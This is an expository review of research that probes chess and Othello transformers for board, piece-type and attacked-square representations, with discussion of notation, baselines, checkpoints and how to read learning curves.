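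When White opens with Nf3, a PGN model has to infer that the move empties g1, since the other white knight, on b1, can reach only a3 and c3. If White later moves the knight to d4 and back, PGN records the return as "Nf3" too, but this time the move empties d4. The effect of the same three characters therefore depends on where the knights are.

UCI records each move's departure square, so the latest move to include a square almost always determines who occupies it. If that move ended on the square, the player who made it still has a piece there. If it started there, the square is empty. A square that has never appeared still has its starting contents. The exceptions are en passant and castling, in which the king and a rook move together but UCI records only the king's squares.

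A piece's type is harder to get from UCI, which gives the start and end squares of a move but doesn't name the piece. For example, a piece on d4 can be identified by tracing it back to f3 and then to g1, where a knight starts. This chain grows with every move the piece makes. Sometimes a single move is enough to identify the piece, since only a knight can go from f3 to d4, but a diagonal move can be made by either a bishop or a queen.

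A UCI model should therefore learn occupancy and colour before piece type, and perhaps learn to identify knights more easily than bishops and queens. A PGN model should learn what has just arrived on a square more easily than which squares have emptied. These expectations are based on the notations, not on measurements during training.

### Scores for pieces that never moved

After the seven moves above, someone who always reported the starting position would still get 56 of the 64 squares right, or 87.5%. The eight errors are on b8, c6, d2, d4, e2, e4, e7 and g1. Later in the game this guess becomes less accurate, but guessing "empty" becomes more accurate as pieces are captured. A probe on an untrained network can combine the two guesses if it can read roughly how far the game has gone. This helps explain the 75% accuracy on untrained chess networks.

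Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used a stricter score that leaves out empty squares and pieces on their starting squares. After the seven moves, only the pawn on e4 and the knights on c6 and d4 count, and the starting-position guess is wrong about all three.

The mask lowered the F1 score of a linear probe on the trained chess model only slightly, from 0.99 to 0.98. A linear probe on an untrained network of the same design scored 0.26.

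The mask matters even more for weak representations of the board. Karvonen and colleagues also tried to reconstruct the board from a sparse autoencoder trained on activations after the chess model's first layer. The reconstruction scored 0.01 with the mask and 0.52 without it, when pieces on their starting squares were counted. Most of the unmasked score came from how far along the PGN text was, which is enough to recover much of the board early in a game.

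An early checkpoint with an unmasked score around 0.5 may have learned little more than how far the game has gone. The masked score is the better one to plot, but because it leaves out pieces on their starting squares, it probably wouldn't penalise a probe that still reports a knight on g1 after the knight has left. In PGN, the hard part is working out which square a piece has left, so a training curve should also include a separate score for squares that have emptied.

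### Asking a model where its knights are

Toshniwal and colleagues tested piece tracking without a probe. During training, they randomly inserted a letter for the piece type before some moves, so that "g1f3" sometimes became "N, g1, f3". At test time, they gave the model a game without piece letters, added an "N", and checked which square it predicted next. The prediction counted as correct if a knight that could legally move stood on that square. To predict reliably, the model needs to track occupancy, colour and type together.

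Toshniwal and colleagues trained 12-layer models on 15,000, 50,000 and 200,000 games. They tested each model on 1,000 positions between 51 and 100 moves into a game, asking about every piece type except pawns, which they left out because pawns move in such limited ways. They also trained models that were given the letters before every move in both training and testing. The last column shows how often plain UCI models, without letters, completed a move from a given square with a destination that the piece there could never reach, even on an empty board.

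| Training games | Finds a piece of the type that moves next | Finds a piece of another movable type | Finds the type that moves next, with letters throughout | Wrong-type moves per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 91.3% | 89.3% | 99.2% | 168 |
| 50,000 | 98.2% | 98.6% | 99.9% | 16 |
| 200,000 | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% | 1 |

With 15,000 games, the error was 8.7% without letters in the game and 0.8% with them, so most of the small model's difficulty seems to be remembering what each piece is. Some of the gap could also arise because the models in the first two result columns saw occasional letters in training games but none in the test games.

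The wrong-type moves support the same conclusion. Fewer than five of the 1,000 predicted destinations were squares that no chess piece could reach from the departure square. The small model had evidently learned how pieces move, but it often mistook one piece for another. The number of moves blocked by another piece fell more slowly as the training set grew, from 48 to 30 to 10.

Tracing a piece back through the game should require precise attention to earlier moves. Toshniwal and colleagues also tested the Performer, a transformer that approximates ordinary attention. It made 235, 41 and 8 wrong-type moves at the three training sizes, more than the ordinary transformer each time. They suggest the Performer has trouble attending to the earlier positions that identify the piece.

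Each row is a different model that finished its own training, so the quick improvement in piece type between 15,000 and 50,000 games does not come from a single training run. Each model went through its games up to ten times, stopping early if the loss on held-out games began to rise. The model trained on 15,000 games may therefore have repeated them ten times, while a checkpoint from the largest run after 150,000 games would have trained on each game only once. Repeating a small set encourages memorisation, so the two could track pieces differently. The comparison shows how much data piece tracking needs, but gives only a rough idea of when it would develop in a single run.

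### Probing the finished models

The table gives probe scores for each type of piece in Karvonen's PGN models. Scores are F1 out of 100, listed first for the pieces of the player about to move and then for the opponent's. Karvonen probed the 8-layer model after layer 6 and the 16-layer model after layer 12.

| Square contains | Untrained, 8 layers | Trained, 8 layers | Trained, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
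| Pawn | 64.1 / 60.4 | 99.7 / 98.0 | 99.4 / 99.7 |
| Knight | 51.9 / 49.4 | 99.1 / 98.6 | 99.7 / 99.3 |
| Bishop | 48.9 / 48.0 | 99.4 / 98.5 | 99.8 / 99.6 |
| Rook | 63.5 / 63.8 | 98.6 / 97.3 | 99.5 / 98.7 |
| Queen | 56.9 / 57.3 | 99.2 / 98.6 | 99.8 / 98.6 |
| King | 68.4 / 65.8 | 99.8 / 98.5 | 99.7 / 98.3 |
| Nothing | 82.1 | 99.3 | 99.7 |

By the end of training, the scores for queens and kings are close to those for pawns, even though each player starts with eight pawns and only one queen and one king. Rooks score lowest in the 8-layer model. Castling may contribute to this, because PGN records it without naming any squares, so the model has to infer where the rook went.

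The untrained scores differ much more. Rooks, kings and pawns often stay on their starting squares for a long time, which makes their positions easier to guess, whereas knights and bishops tend to leave early. A training curve for rooks would therefore start about 15 points above one for bishops, so each piece type needs its own baseline.

In the 8-layer model, scores for all six piece types are higher for the player about to move than for the opponent. The next move uses one of that player's pieces, so mistakes about them may raise the training loss more. The 16-layer model shows the same difference for every type except pawns.

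Rare events may be a bigger problem than rare pieces. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million games in UCI notation. It predicted legal moves 99.9% of the time, and most of its illegal moves came immediately after a pawn promotion. Davis and colleagues attribute these errors to the rarity of promotions, which change a piece's type and happen in only about a third of games. If they are right, the model may also learn promotions late in training, but they examined only the finished model.

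#### Accuracy by layer

Karvonen's 8-layer model represents the board most accurately after layer 6, but the 16-layer model doesn't reach similar accuracy until layer 12. The deeper model spreads the calculation over twice as many layers and ends up with a slightly more accurate board. Karvonen had expected a model to compute the board as early as possible and use the remaining layers to choose a move.

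Davis and colleagues measured accuracy on all 64 squares with 13-label linear probes. A probe on the embedding, which contains only the latest token and its position in the sequence, scored 78%. Accuracy rose to 82% after the first layer, 90% after the third and 95% after the sixth, then fell to 93% or 94% from the ninth layer on. The best layers close about 77% of the gap between the embedding's 78% and perfect accuracy.

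Davis and colleagues' best score is lower than Karvonen's 99.1%, but this doesn't show that training on UCI notation makes a model represent the board less accurately. Davis and colleagues probed the last five tokens of each game, some of which fall halfway through a move, while Karvonen probed positions from throughout the game. The studies also differed in notation, model size and number of probe examples.

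Editing experiments suggest where the model uses this information. Karvonen deleted a piece from the 8-layer model's activations at one layer at a time. Editing the fifth layer worked best, with 85.5% of the model's moves legal on the edited board. Editing the eighth layer gave 42.5%, barely above the 41.0% without any edit. Davis and colleagues made similar edits to their own model, which on average gave 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal on the edited board.

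#### Separate directions for type and colour

Davis and colleagues trained probes for a piece's type, for its colour, and for both together. The weights of the joint probe were approximately the sum of the other two. For a white knight on square *s*, this means

$$\mathbf{w}_{s,\text{white knight}} \approx \mathbf{w}_{s,\text{white}} + \mathbf{w}_{s,\text{knight}}$$

The finished model therefore seems to store a piece's colour and type along partly independent directions. During training, a clear direction for "white" on a square could appear before one for "knight". But Davis and colleagues don't report separate accuracies for type and colour, so their results don't show which is easier to read, let alone which the model learns first.

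It is less clear whether chess models store colour as white and black or as mine and yours. Karvonen labelled pieces as mine or yours, as Nanda and colleagues had in Othello, and later wrote with colleagues that linear probes in chess had worked only with these relative labels. But *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* used white and black labels, with the same probes for both players' turns, and its probes correctly identified 97% of squares in the paper's best model trained only to predict moves.

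If the activations contained only relative colours, those probes would have to guess each piece's colour from its square and the stage of the game, and they probably wouldn't do so well. Relative labels are also less useful in chess than in Othello, because White's pawns move up the board and Black's move down. Swapping the colours of all the pieces therefore doesn't give the other player the same moves unless the board is also turned round. Chess models may differ in which encoding they use, and some may use both. Until this is settled, a flat curve of colour accuracy may only reflect the wrong choice of labels, as in Othello.

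### Effects of training data and objective

*Verification of the Implicit World Model* (Balogh and Jelasity) compares 24 chess models that share a 12-layer design but differ in their training games and objectives. Some learned from random legal games, and others from strong players' games (Millionbase), games played by the chess engine Stockfish, or ordinary online games (Lichess).

The standard objective was to predict the next token. Another objective rewarded the model for spreading its probability equally over all legal choices. Other models were trained to output the board as well as predict moves. Balogh and Jelasity used linear probes to read the board from the last layer. The last three columns below count only squares where there is a piece or the probe predicts one.

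| Training games | All squares, next token | Piece squares, next token | Piece squares, all legal choices | Piece squares, next token and board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 84% | 60% | 56% | 95% |
| 2 million random | 92% | 79% | 68% | 100% |
| 10 million random | 96% | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| 500,000 Millionbase | 90% | 75% | 70% | 97% |
| 8 million Stockfish | 96% | 89% | 87% | 100% |
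| 16 million Lichess | 97% | 92% | 93% | 100% |

Empty squares again inflate the scores. Every error falls on a piece square as defined here, so the share of piece squares can be calculated from the two next-token columns. In the Lichess games, the probe mislabelled 3.0% of all squares and 8.2% of piece squares, so piece squares made up about 37% of the board. The other 63% were empty squares that the probe labelled correctly. As games went on, the probes became worse at identifying pieces, but the growing number of empty squares kept their overall accuracy high.

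More games helped with every objective. For random games, the score on piece squares rose from 60% to 88% as the training set grew from 500,000 to 10 million games. Each model went through its games three times, with 512 games per step, so the three random-game models trained for about 2,900, 11,700 and 58,600 steps. Because training time grew with the amount of data, this series is somewhat closer to a training curve than Toshniwal's. But the learning rate fell almost to zero by the end of each run, so the 2,900-step model differs from a checkpoint 2,900 steps into the longest run.

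At 500,000 games, the model trained on Millionbase scored 75% on piece squares, while the one trained on random games scored 60%. The Millionbase model may have scored higher because strong players put their pieces on familiar squares, which are easier to guess, rather than because it tracks pieces better. Balogh and Jelasity give no scores for untrained networks, which would show how much easier the guessing is.

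Training on all legal choices lowered the score on piece squares for every dataset except Lichess. One might expect it to improve the representation of the board, since it penalises the model for missing any legal move. The drop may have occurred because the probes read only the last layer, where the output depends more directly on the legal moves than on the board used to compute them. Probes on the middle layers could give a different result.

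Adding the board to the training objective raised the piece score for 500,000 random games from 60% to 95%. The network was therefore large enough to represent the board in a linearly readable form, but predicting moves had not led it to do this fully. The legal-move rate barely changed, from 96.3% to 96.1%. A training curve for such a model would mostly show how well it learned to output the board, so it couldn't show how a board representation develops from move lists alone.

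### Chess models saved during training

The best-known study to probe a chess network at successive training checkpoints used AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues found, for example, that the network represented whether a player still had both bishops. According to *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026), this concept was clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers. But AlphaZero receives the position of every piece as input, so its checkpoints can show when it learned concepts about the board, but not when a network learns to work out the board from moves.

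The chess studies above that infer the board from moves used finished models. Karvonen also probed untrained networks, and the studies of training-set size compared separate training runs. None of them tracked occupancy, colour and type through the training of a single model, so they don't show whether the three become readable at different times or whether queens and other rare pieces lag behind pawns during training.

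A newer set of models could fill part of this gap. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained chess models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then fine-tuned some of them on chess puzzles and trained those further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct solutions.

Pre2Post-Chess-RL's *Chess-RL-Models* contains 680 checkpoints from 28 of these reinforcement-learning runs, mostly saved every 100 steps. They can't show how a model first learns the board, because every run starts from a model already trained on games. The models from before reinforcement learning are in a companion release, *Chess-Pretrain-Models*, under matching names. The names of the 20-million-parameter models list ten amounts of training, from 0.53 billion to 53 billion tokens. pavelslab-nyu's *ChessQwen3Base* contains pretrained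 models arranged by size and by the share of a fixed computing budget spent on pretraining.

Shen and colleagues refer both to pretrained checkpoints and to training runs of different lengths, so it is unclear whether the models of one size are successive checkpoints from a single run. If each model comes from its own run, the collection has the same weakness as the comparisons of training-set size. Shen and colleagues used the models to study how pretraining affects later reinforcement learning, and they don't list board probes among their contributions. It is also unclear whether anyone else has probed these models.

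The models may be of limited use for this question anyway. Their notation gives the piece type, departure square and arrival square of every move, followed by a marker for special cases such as castling. The model therefore doesn't have to infer which square a knight left or keep track of what kind of piece stood there, which were the two main difficulties described above. The latest mention of a square usually gives its contents directly, so there is little reason to expect piece type to lag behind occupancy.

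Even the shortest runs used about 200 million tokens, or some 50 million moves at four tokens each. Toshniwal's model trained on 50,000 games processed at most 37 million moves, counting repeats, and already found the right piece about 98% of the time. The new models may therefore have learned most piece positions before the first available checkpoint.

Retraining one of Karvonen's models and saving it often, especially near the start, would give better evidence. The 8-layer model took 72 hours to train on a single consumer graphics card. At each checkpoint, a researcher could fit one probe for whether a square is occupied and two more, on occupied squares only, for the piece's colour and type. Squares that a piece has just left should be scored separately. Repeating the experiment with the same games in UCI would show whether the order of learning depends on the notation. If the reasoning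 above is right, probe accuracy should rise later for emptied squares in the PGN model and for piece types in the UCI model.

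## Attacked squares, checks and legal moves in chess

A chess model that tracks every piece still has to compute which squares those pieces attack. Whether a rook, bishop or queen attacks a square depends on the piece's type, its location and whether all the squares in between are empty. One might therefore expect probes to decode attacked squares later in training than piece positions.

### A rook behind a pawn

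Suppose White has a rook on e1 and a pawn on e4, and Black has a pawn on d5 and the king on e8. The other squares on the e-file, the column from e1 to e8, are empty. The rook attacks e2 and e3 but nothing further up the file, because White's pawn blocks it. White's pawn then captures the pawn on d5. The rook hasn't moved, but it now attacks every square from e2 to e8, so Black is in check. If Black puts a bishop on e7, the rook attacks the bishop instead of the king, and Black is no longer in check.

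In UCI, White's capture is written e4d5, which gives both squares whose contents change. To detect the check, a model has to combine the newly empty e4 with the positions of a rook and a king, which aren't part of the move's notation.

If the residual stream already contains the piece positions in linear form, this takes one more nonlinear step. Let *r<sub>a</sub>* be 1 if an enemy rook or queen stands on square *a* and 0 otherwise, and let *o<sub>k</sub>* be 1 if square *k* is occupied. For a square *b* in the same row or column as *a*, the attack is

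$$A_{a \to b} = \max\left(0,\; r_a - \sum_{k \text{ between } a \text{ and } b} o_k\right)$$

For e1 and e8, this gives max(0, 1 − 1) = 0 before the capture and max(0, 1 − 0) = 1 after it. A single neuron can compute this for one pair of squares. The board has 896 such pairs along rows and columns, and 560 along diagonals for bishops and queens, so an MLP with 2,048 neurons, as in Othello-GPT, would have enough neurons for all of them.

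An enemy can attack a square from several directions, and each blocker matters only for the attacker behind it, so no single weighted sum of the pieces identifies attacked squares correctly in every case. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum, so an accurate one for attacked squares would be good evidence that the model had computed the attacks itself.

A model may not learn in the order these reasons lead us to expect. Attacks by knights, kings and pawns can't be blocked, so a model could learn directly from the latest token that g1f3 usually brings a knight within reach of e5 and g5, long before it could track a whole position.

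Raw probe scores could also exaggerate the delay. Whether the rook attacks e8 depends on seven squares, from e1 to e7, so errors on single squares add up, as they do for whole boards. If the errors are independent, 95% accuracy per square gives a 70% chance of getting all seven right, and 99% gives 93%. Probe accuracy on long-range attacks would therefore tend to lag behind accuracy on piece positions, even in a model that had computed attacks from the start.

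### Threats in AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues probed AlphaZero throughout a training run of one million steps, producing the most detailed record of when a chess network acquires such facts. AlphaZero is a convolutional network that learned by playing against itself. Its input includes a separate 8 by 8 grid for each type of piece on each side, for the current position and the seven before it. Because the input already gives the piece locations, the probe accuracy curves are evidence about when the network learns threats, not where the pieces are.

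The training program saved a checkpoint of the network every 1,000 steps. At many of these checkpoints, McGrath and colleagues trained a separate linear probe for each concept at each of the network's 20 blocks. They took 93 concepts from the evaluation function of the chess engine Stockfish and programmed another 116 themselves. These 116 include whether the player to move is in check, whether that player can capture the enemy queen, and whether a capture is possible on each of eight chosen squares.

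The probes used the same positions from human games at every checkpoint. For yes-or-no concepts, half the examples were positive, and the score runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for perfect accuracy. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw input, to see what the network had added to it, and on random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit arbitrary data.

Probe accuracy for many concepts began to rise at around 32,000 steps. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position poorly until 16,000 steps, and their accuracy levelled off at 128,000. They could predict the number of pieces at every layer and checkpoint, since they can count the pieces from the input.

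A separate analysis used six Stockfish scores to predict AlphaZero's evaluation of each position. Material, the total value of the pieces, began to matter at 16,000 steps. Threats, mobility and king safety began to matter from 32,000 steps, about when probes could first read many of these concepts. This order doesn't show that the network learned attacks after piece locations.

In the trained network, probes for check and queen captures improved over the first few layers. McGrath and colleagues attribute this to the network's convolutions, which each combine only neighbouring squares, so information about a distant rook takes several layers to arrive. They broke the activations down into recurring patterns and found diagonal moves of at most three squares in the first layer. A pattern in the third layer appeared to count the enemy pieces that could move to each square, in effect a map of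 attacked squares. A transformer that reads move lists doesn't have this limit on distance, so it needn't compute attacks over the same number of layers.

Probes predicted Stockfish's threat score best from an early layer of the trained network, and much less well from later layers. A curve for the last layer alone would have missed much of what the network had learned. The probes may also have missed some of it, because McGrath and colleagues penalised them for using many activations. A probe penalised in this way might use only the squares where queens are most often captured and miss the same information on other squares.

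A repeat of the analysis on a second AlphaZero training run found that the concepts developed very similarly. However, of four AlphaZero runs, two ended up strongly preferring one reply to the Ruy Lopez opening, while the other two preferred a different one.

Even so, the figure of 32,000 steps partly reflects how AlphaZero gets its training games. It switched to a newer copy of the network for self-play every 1,000 steps, so the games improved as the network did. McGrath and colleagues note that standard openings would have appeared at a different time if they had updated the self-play network more or less often. A model trained on a fixed collection of games does not affect its training data in this way.

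### Learning to make legal moves

A transformer can also receive the board directly. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter model on about 525 million positions. Its input was a FEN string, a line of text that gives the contents of every square, the player to move and details such as castling rights, but not the earlier moves. The model learned to predict the move that Stockfish ranked best, choosing from 1,968 possible moves with no restriction to legal ones.

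At first, the model spread its probability almost evenly over all moves. It then learned to move only its own side's pieces. In the position Mészáros and colleagues use to illustrate this stage, it had also learned that one of the pawns couldn't move. Next, its top prediction became legal in most positions, and then it put nearly all its probability on legal moves. Most of the change came early in a run of 10 million steps.

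Mészáros and colleagues describe the last two stages as learning to generate one legal move and then learning to identify all of them, but their measurements support a weaker conclusion. The second measure is the total probability of all legal moves, which would be 100% even if the model gave all its probability to a single legal move. The first measure, whether the model's top prediction is legal, is also easier to satisfy. A model that gives 30% to one legal move and spreads the other 70% thinly over hundreds of illegal ones already meets it. Some of the gap between the two curves would therefore appear even if the model learned all the rules together.

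They also measured how well the model had learned the moves of each type of piece, using boards with only the two kings and pieces of that type. These boards test whether the model has learned that a rook moves in straight lines, but they are a much weaker test of whether it accounts for blockers, because so few pieces are in the way.

The finished model made only legal moves in 1,000 ordinary puzzles. In another 1,000 puzzles, with combinations of pieces that Mészáros and colleagues had removed from the training data, it made four illegal moves. All four involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it shields its own king from attack. Of these puzzles, 342 had a pinned piece on the board, so the model failed in about 1% of those. To recognise a pin, the model has to work out what an enemy piece would attack if the piece in between moved away.

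### A model's first check

In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained transformers on Lichess games, with each move as one token. For one experiment they kept only games without a check, about 9% of the total. They then gave each model 1,704 other games, each cut off right after the first check, and examined its predictions for the next move.

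A player in check must move the king to safety, capture the checking piece or block the line of attack. The models' training games contained no examples of these responses, but they did contain related evidence, since no player ever moved the king onto an attacked square or moved a pinned piece away from the line it was blocking.

The table compares these models with models trained on ordinary games, whose results are in brackets. Marosi and Antal matched each pair by how well the models predicted the moves before the first check.

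| Parameters | Moves in training | Probability on legal replies | Best legal reply is the one played | Prefers the legal move on both boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.7 million | 600 million (200 million) | 45% (85%) | 65% (68%) | 65% (93%) |
| 24 million | 600 million (200 million) | 48% (89%) | 66% (71%) | 70% (96%) |
| 64 million | 600 million (200 million) | 51% (91%) | 67% (71%) | 75% (97%) |
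| 163 million | 450 million (150 million) | 52% (90%) | 68% (70%) | 78% (97%) |

The fourth column covers positions with at least two legal replies and shows how often the model's top-ranked legal reply matched the player's move. The models come close to those trained on ordinary games, but this test excludes illegal moves, so a model that failed to detect the check could still score well by ranking sensible moves highly.

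The last column is better evidence that the models respond to the check. Each test uses two positions in which the same piece can make the same two quiet moves. One move resolves the check on the first board only, and the other does so on the second board only. A model that always chose the same move would never be right on both boards, and independent random choices would be right on both 25% of the time. All four models scored far above 25%, even when each game appeared in only one pair, which lowered the scores to between 57% and 72%.

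Larger models did better on every measure, even though the largest trained on fewer moves. Marosi and Antal trained one model of each size and tested each at only one checkpoint, so the table doesn't show how these abilities developed during training.

A related experiment tested models at several checkpoints. These models read ordinary games, including the replies to check, but the training loss excluded every prediction made while a player was in check. Training on the other moves still gradually improved the replies to check. In the 9.7-million-parameter models, the probability assigned to legal replies rose from 29% after 97 million moves to 37% after 619 million. In the 64-million-parameter models, it rose from 28% after 97 million moves to 40% after 322 million and 48% after 1.93 billion.

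Much of this improvement probably came from positions where the king wasn't in check but some moves would have exposed it. Marosi and Antal estimated how much the rest of the training data contributed to the handling of checks. That contribution fell by 63% when they also left these positions out of the training penalty, compared with 19% or 33% when they left out random groups of positions.

The models also handled some kinds of check better than others. Marosi and Antal took the smallest model trained on games without checks and trained it further on 3,072 replies to knight checks, which a player can't block. The probability it gave to legal replies rose from 57% to 90% for other knight checks, but fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply. Training on the same number of blocking examples raised the latter figure to 89%. A probe for "in check" could therefore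 do well even if the model still made mistakes about the squares between the attacker and the king, so knight checks and long-range checks need separate scores.

### An attack representation at 24 checkpoints

The same study comes closest to probing for attacked squares at several stages of training. Marosi and Antal measured how much less likely the model was to move the king to an adjacent square when that square was attacked than when it was safe. They then searched the residual stream for eight dimensions that carried this difference. They did this at three checkpoints in each of eight training runs that left out replies to check.

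Replacing those eight dimensions with their average values removed 50% to 64% of the difference, at least five times as much as replacing eight random dimensions did. This worked at all 24 checkpoints, including the earliest, taken after about 97 million moves. By then, the models already used information about attacked squares to choose king moves.

The result doesn't show when the model learned that information relative to piece positions, because Marosi and Antal don't report piece-location scores for the same checkpoints. The first checkpoint comes after 97 million moves, which is more than a million games. Judging by Toshniwal's models, most piece tracking may have developed before then.

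Marosi and Antal also fitted ordinary probes to their chess models, but they report how the scores vary with loss, not when each fact became readable. None of the move-list studies discussed so far plots probe accuracy for attacked squares or checks during training, so they don't test how models progress from representing piece positions to representing attacks.

### Why legal-move rate is a poor substitute

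Researchers often record the legal-move rate during training, but it is a weak guide to when a model learns which squares are attacked, because most legal moves don't depend on what the enemy attacks. A player needs to know the attacked squares to move the king, respect pins and answer checks. In Marosi and Antal's games, the player to move was in check in only 7.1% of positions. A model that played an illegal move whenever it was in check, but always moved legally otherwise, would still have a legal-move rate of 92.9%. If it answered half of the checks legally, the rate would be about 96.5%, close to the 97.7% of Toshniwal's best UCI model.

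The rate also doesn't show why a move was illegal. A model may have a rook on the wrong square, fail to account for a pawn in its path or fail to respond to a check. Marosi and Antal separated these errors for the 64-million-parameter model trained without replies to check. When in check, it put about half of its probability on moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a model trained normally. That share stayed between 46% and 50% through most of training, even while the probability on legal replies rose. The improvement must have come mainly from fewer mistakes of other kinds, such as moving the king to another attacked square or choosing a move that no piece could make. A rising legal-move curve would have looked like progress on checks, although the model failed to account for them about as often as before.

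There was also a gap in timing for AlphaZero. McGrath and colleagues write that it learned to put most of its probability on legal moves from its initial random games, which it used up within 250 steps. Probe accuracy for many of the concepts they tested began to rise only around 32,000 steps.

A model also needs only one legal move per position to achieve a high legal-move rate, while an attack probe has to classify all 64 squares. A model may contain attack information without using it to choose its next move, just as the one-layer Othello models contained board information they didn't use.

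A direct test would fit probes for pieces and for attacked squares at the same checkpoints of a move-list model, starting well before 97 million moves. The model should be trained on UCI, because PGN adds a plus sign to every checking move, so a probe could detect check from the notation alone. A suitable baseline for the attack probe would be the squares the pieces would attack if nothing could block them, similar to the no-flip board in Othello. In the rook example, this baseline is wrong about e8 while the pawn stands on e4 and right once the pawn has left. Squares whose status depends on a blocker should therefore be scored separately. If the model does learn attacks after piece positions, that score should rise only once probes can reliably read both the rook and the squares in front of it.

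## Gradual rise or sudden jumps

Mean probe accuracy can rise smoothly even if a network learns every square abruptly. Imagine that accuracy on each of the 64 squares climbs from 60% to 100% within 500 steps, and that a new square begins its climb about every 312 steps, so that the last one finishes after about 20,000. A single square gains 8 points per 100 steps while it climbs. But only one or two squares are climbing at any moment, 1.6 on average, so the mean gains

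$$\frac{1.6 \times 8}{64} = 0.2 \text{ points per 100 steps}$$

The mean would rise in an almost straight line. It equals 60% plus 40 points times the share of squares that have already jumped, so its shape depends almost entirely on when the squares jump, not how quickly each one does. If half the squares had jumped together, the mean would have jumped by 20 points.

A jump in mean per-square accuracy is safer to interpret than a smooth rise. The mean can't rise faster than accuracy on the fastest-improving square, so a large jump requires many squares to jump at about the same time. This doesn't apply to whole-board accuracy, which can jump even when every square improves steadily.

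A histogram of the squares' accuracies at a single checkpoint, taken from the middle of the learning period, can sometimes distinguish a gradual rise from sudden jumps. At step 10,000 of the imagined run, mean accuracy is about 80%, with 31 squares at 100%, 32 at 60% and one in between. If the network had learned all the squares gradually and together, all 64 would be near 80%. Real squares differ in difficulty, so their scores would be less neatly grouped, but the histogram would still be informative.

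### Jumps inside a smooth loss

The training loss averages over even more than a board probe does, since it covers every move of every game. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) looked for jumps that this averaging hides in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They trained a 3-layer transformer to add pairs of three-digit numbers and measured its loss on 5,000 output tokens every 20 steps. The average loss levelled off around step 1,000 of 10,000.

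They first grouped tokens whose losses fell in similar ways. The groups largely matched the position of the digit in the answer, but cases where the model had to carry a 1 made up at most 51% of any group. No group had a breakthrough after step 1,000, which they call a hidden breakthrough.

They then also split each token's loss by direction in the space of the network's weights. Between one measurement and the next, the loss on example *x* changes by approximately

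$$\Delta L(x) \approx \sum_b g_b(x)\, d_b$$

where each *b* is one direction, *g<sub>b</sub>*(*x*) is the slope of the loss along it, and *d<sub>b</sub>* is how far the weights moved along it. Each term is the loss change due to movement in that direction. Their full method adds a correction for curvature, and it uses the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. When they grouped tokens by these separate contributions, the best group for carrying contained 97% such cases, and 35.5% of groups had a hidden breakthrough.

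Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the point where a curve accelerates most, and even a gentle curve has such a point. The percentage therefore reflects how many groups have their sharpest bend late, but not how sharp those bends are. Their plots do show sudden changes along some directions, but a drop along one direction can coincide with a rise along another, so a sudden change along one direction needn't be a jump in what the model can do.

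The experiment suggests that even a separate curve for each of Othello's 64 squares might be too coarse. Whether D4 is "mine" can depend on flips along a row, a column or either diagonal, just as a digit in a sum can depend on both addition and carrying. If the network learns these at different times, the curve for D4 could be smooth as well. A researcher could split the scores further, for instance by the direction of the line that last flipped the disc.

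### Accuracy, log-loss and log-odds

The choice of axes can also create or remove a jump. The figures below are invented and describe a probe that labels each disc "mine" or "yours". Log-loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the right answer. The figures assume that the probe's confidence always equals its accuracy. Log-odds is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

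| Training step | Accuracy | Log-loss | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50.0% | 0.69 | 0.0 |
| 1,000 | 75.0% | 0.56 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 90.0% | 0.33 | 2.2 |
| 4,000 | 96.4% | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 8,000 | 98.8% | 0.07 | 4.4 |
| 16,000 | 99.6% | 0.03 | 5.5 |

When accuracy is plotted against training steps on a linear scale, 40 points of its 49.6-point rise occur in the first tenth of the plot, so the curve looks like a jump followed by a plateau. The same data form a straight line when log-odds are plotted against the logarithm of the step. The apparent moment of learning also depends on the metric. Between consecutive rows, accuracy rises most from step 500 to 1,000, while log-loss falls most from step 1,000 to 2,000.

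A logarithmic step axis can mislead in the other direction, by making steady progress look like a late surge. The mean in the 64-square example rises at a constant rate, with half of its 40-point gain coming between steps 10,000 and 20,000. On a logarithmic axis, those steps span only a single doubling at the far right.

Log-odds also distorts changes in accuracy, treating a rise from 99% to 99.5% as about equal to one from 50% to 67%, and it is undefined at 100%. No scale suits every purpose, so a jump is more convincing if it appears on all of them. Suppose a square goes from 60% to 99% within 500 steps. If the rise begins at step 10,000, it spans about a fourteenth of a doubling in step count and looks abrupt on any axis. If it begins at step 500, it spans a full doubling and may just be part of the fast early progress that most networks make.

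Mészáros and colleagues describe such a curve for their chess transformer, whose probabilities for legal moves changed mostly early in training and then slowly approached 100%. Their description fits either an early jump or steady progress like that in the table.

### The gaps between saved models

The public *MetaOthello* models are the obvious place to look for a jump in Othello. Each single-game model has five saved copies, from about steps 4,900, 24,000, 244,000, 732,000 and 1.2 million.

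Suppose the three-way probe scored 81% at the first of these checkpoints and 99% at the second. The rise could have taken all 19,500 steps between them or only 500, and changing the plot's axes would not show which. The series could still show which of two facts became readable first, if one did so before step 4,900 and the other after step 24,000. It could also rule out a single jump for the whole board, if mean accuracy were well below its final value at several consecutive checkpoints and rose from each to the next. If a checkpoint fell in the middle of the learning period, the histogram of single squares would be worth plotting.

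The first copy may come too late for that. The Othello model in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* trained for only 5,000 steps, on about a quarter as many games as one *MetaOthello* epoch contains. By the end, probes could read the board from it, though less accurately than from larger models. The step counts aren't directly comparable, because that model's learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, was 0.001, twenty times the peak rate in *MetaOthello*.

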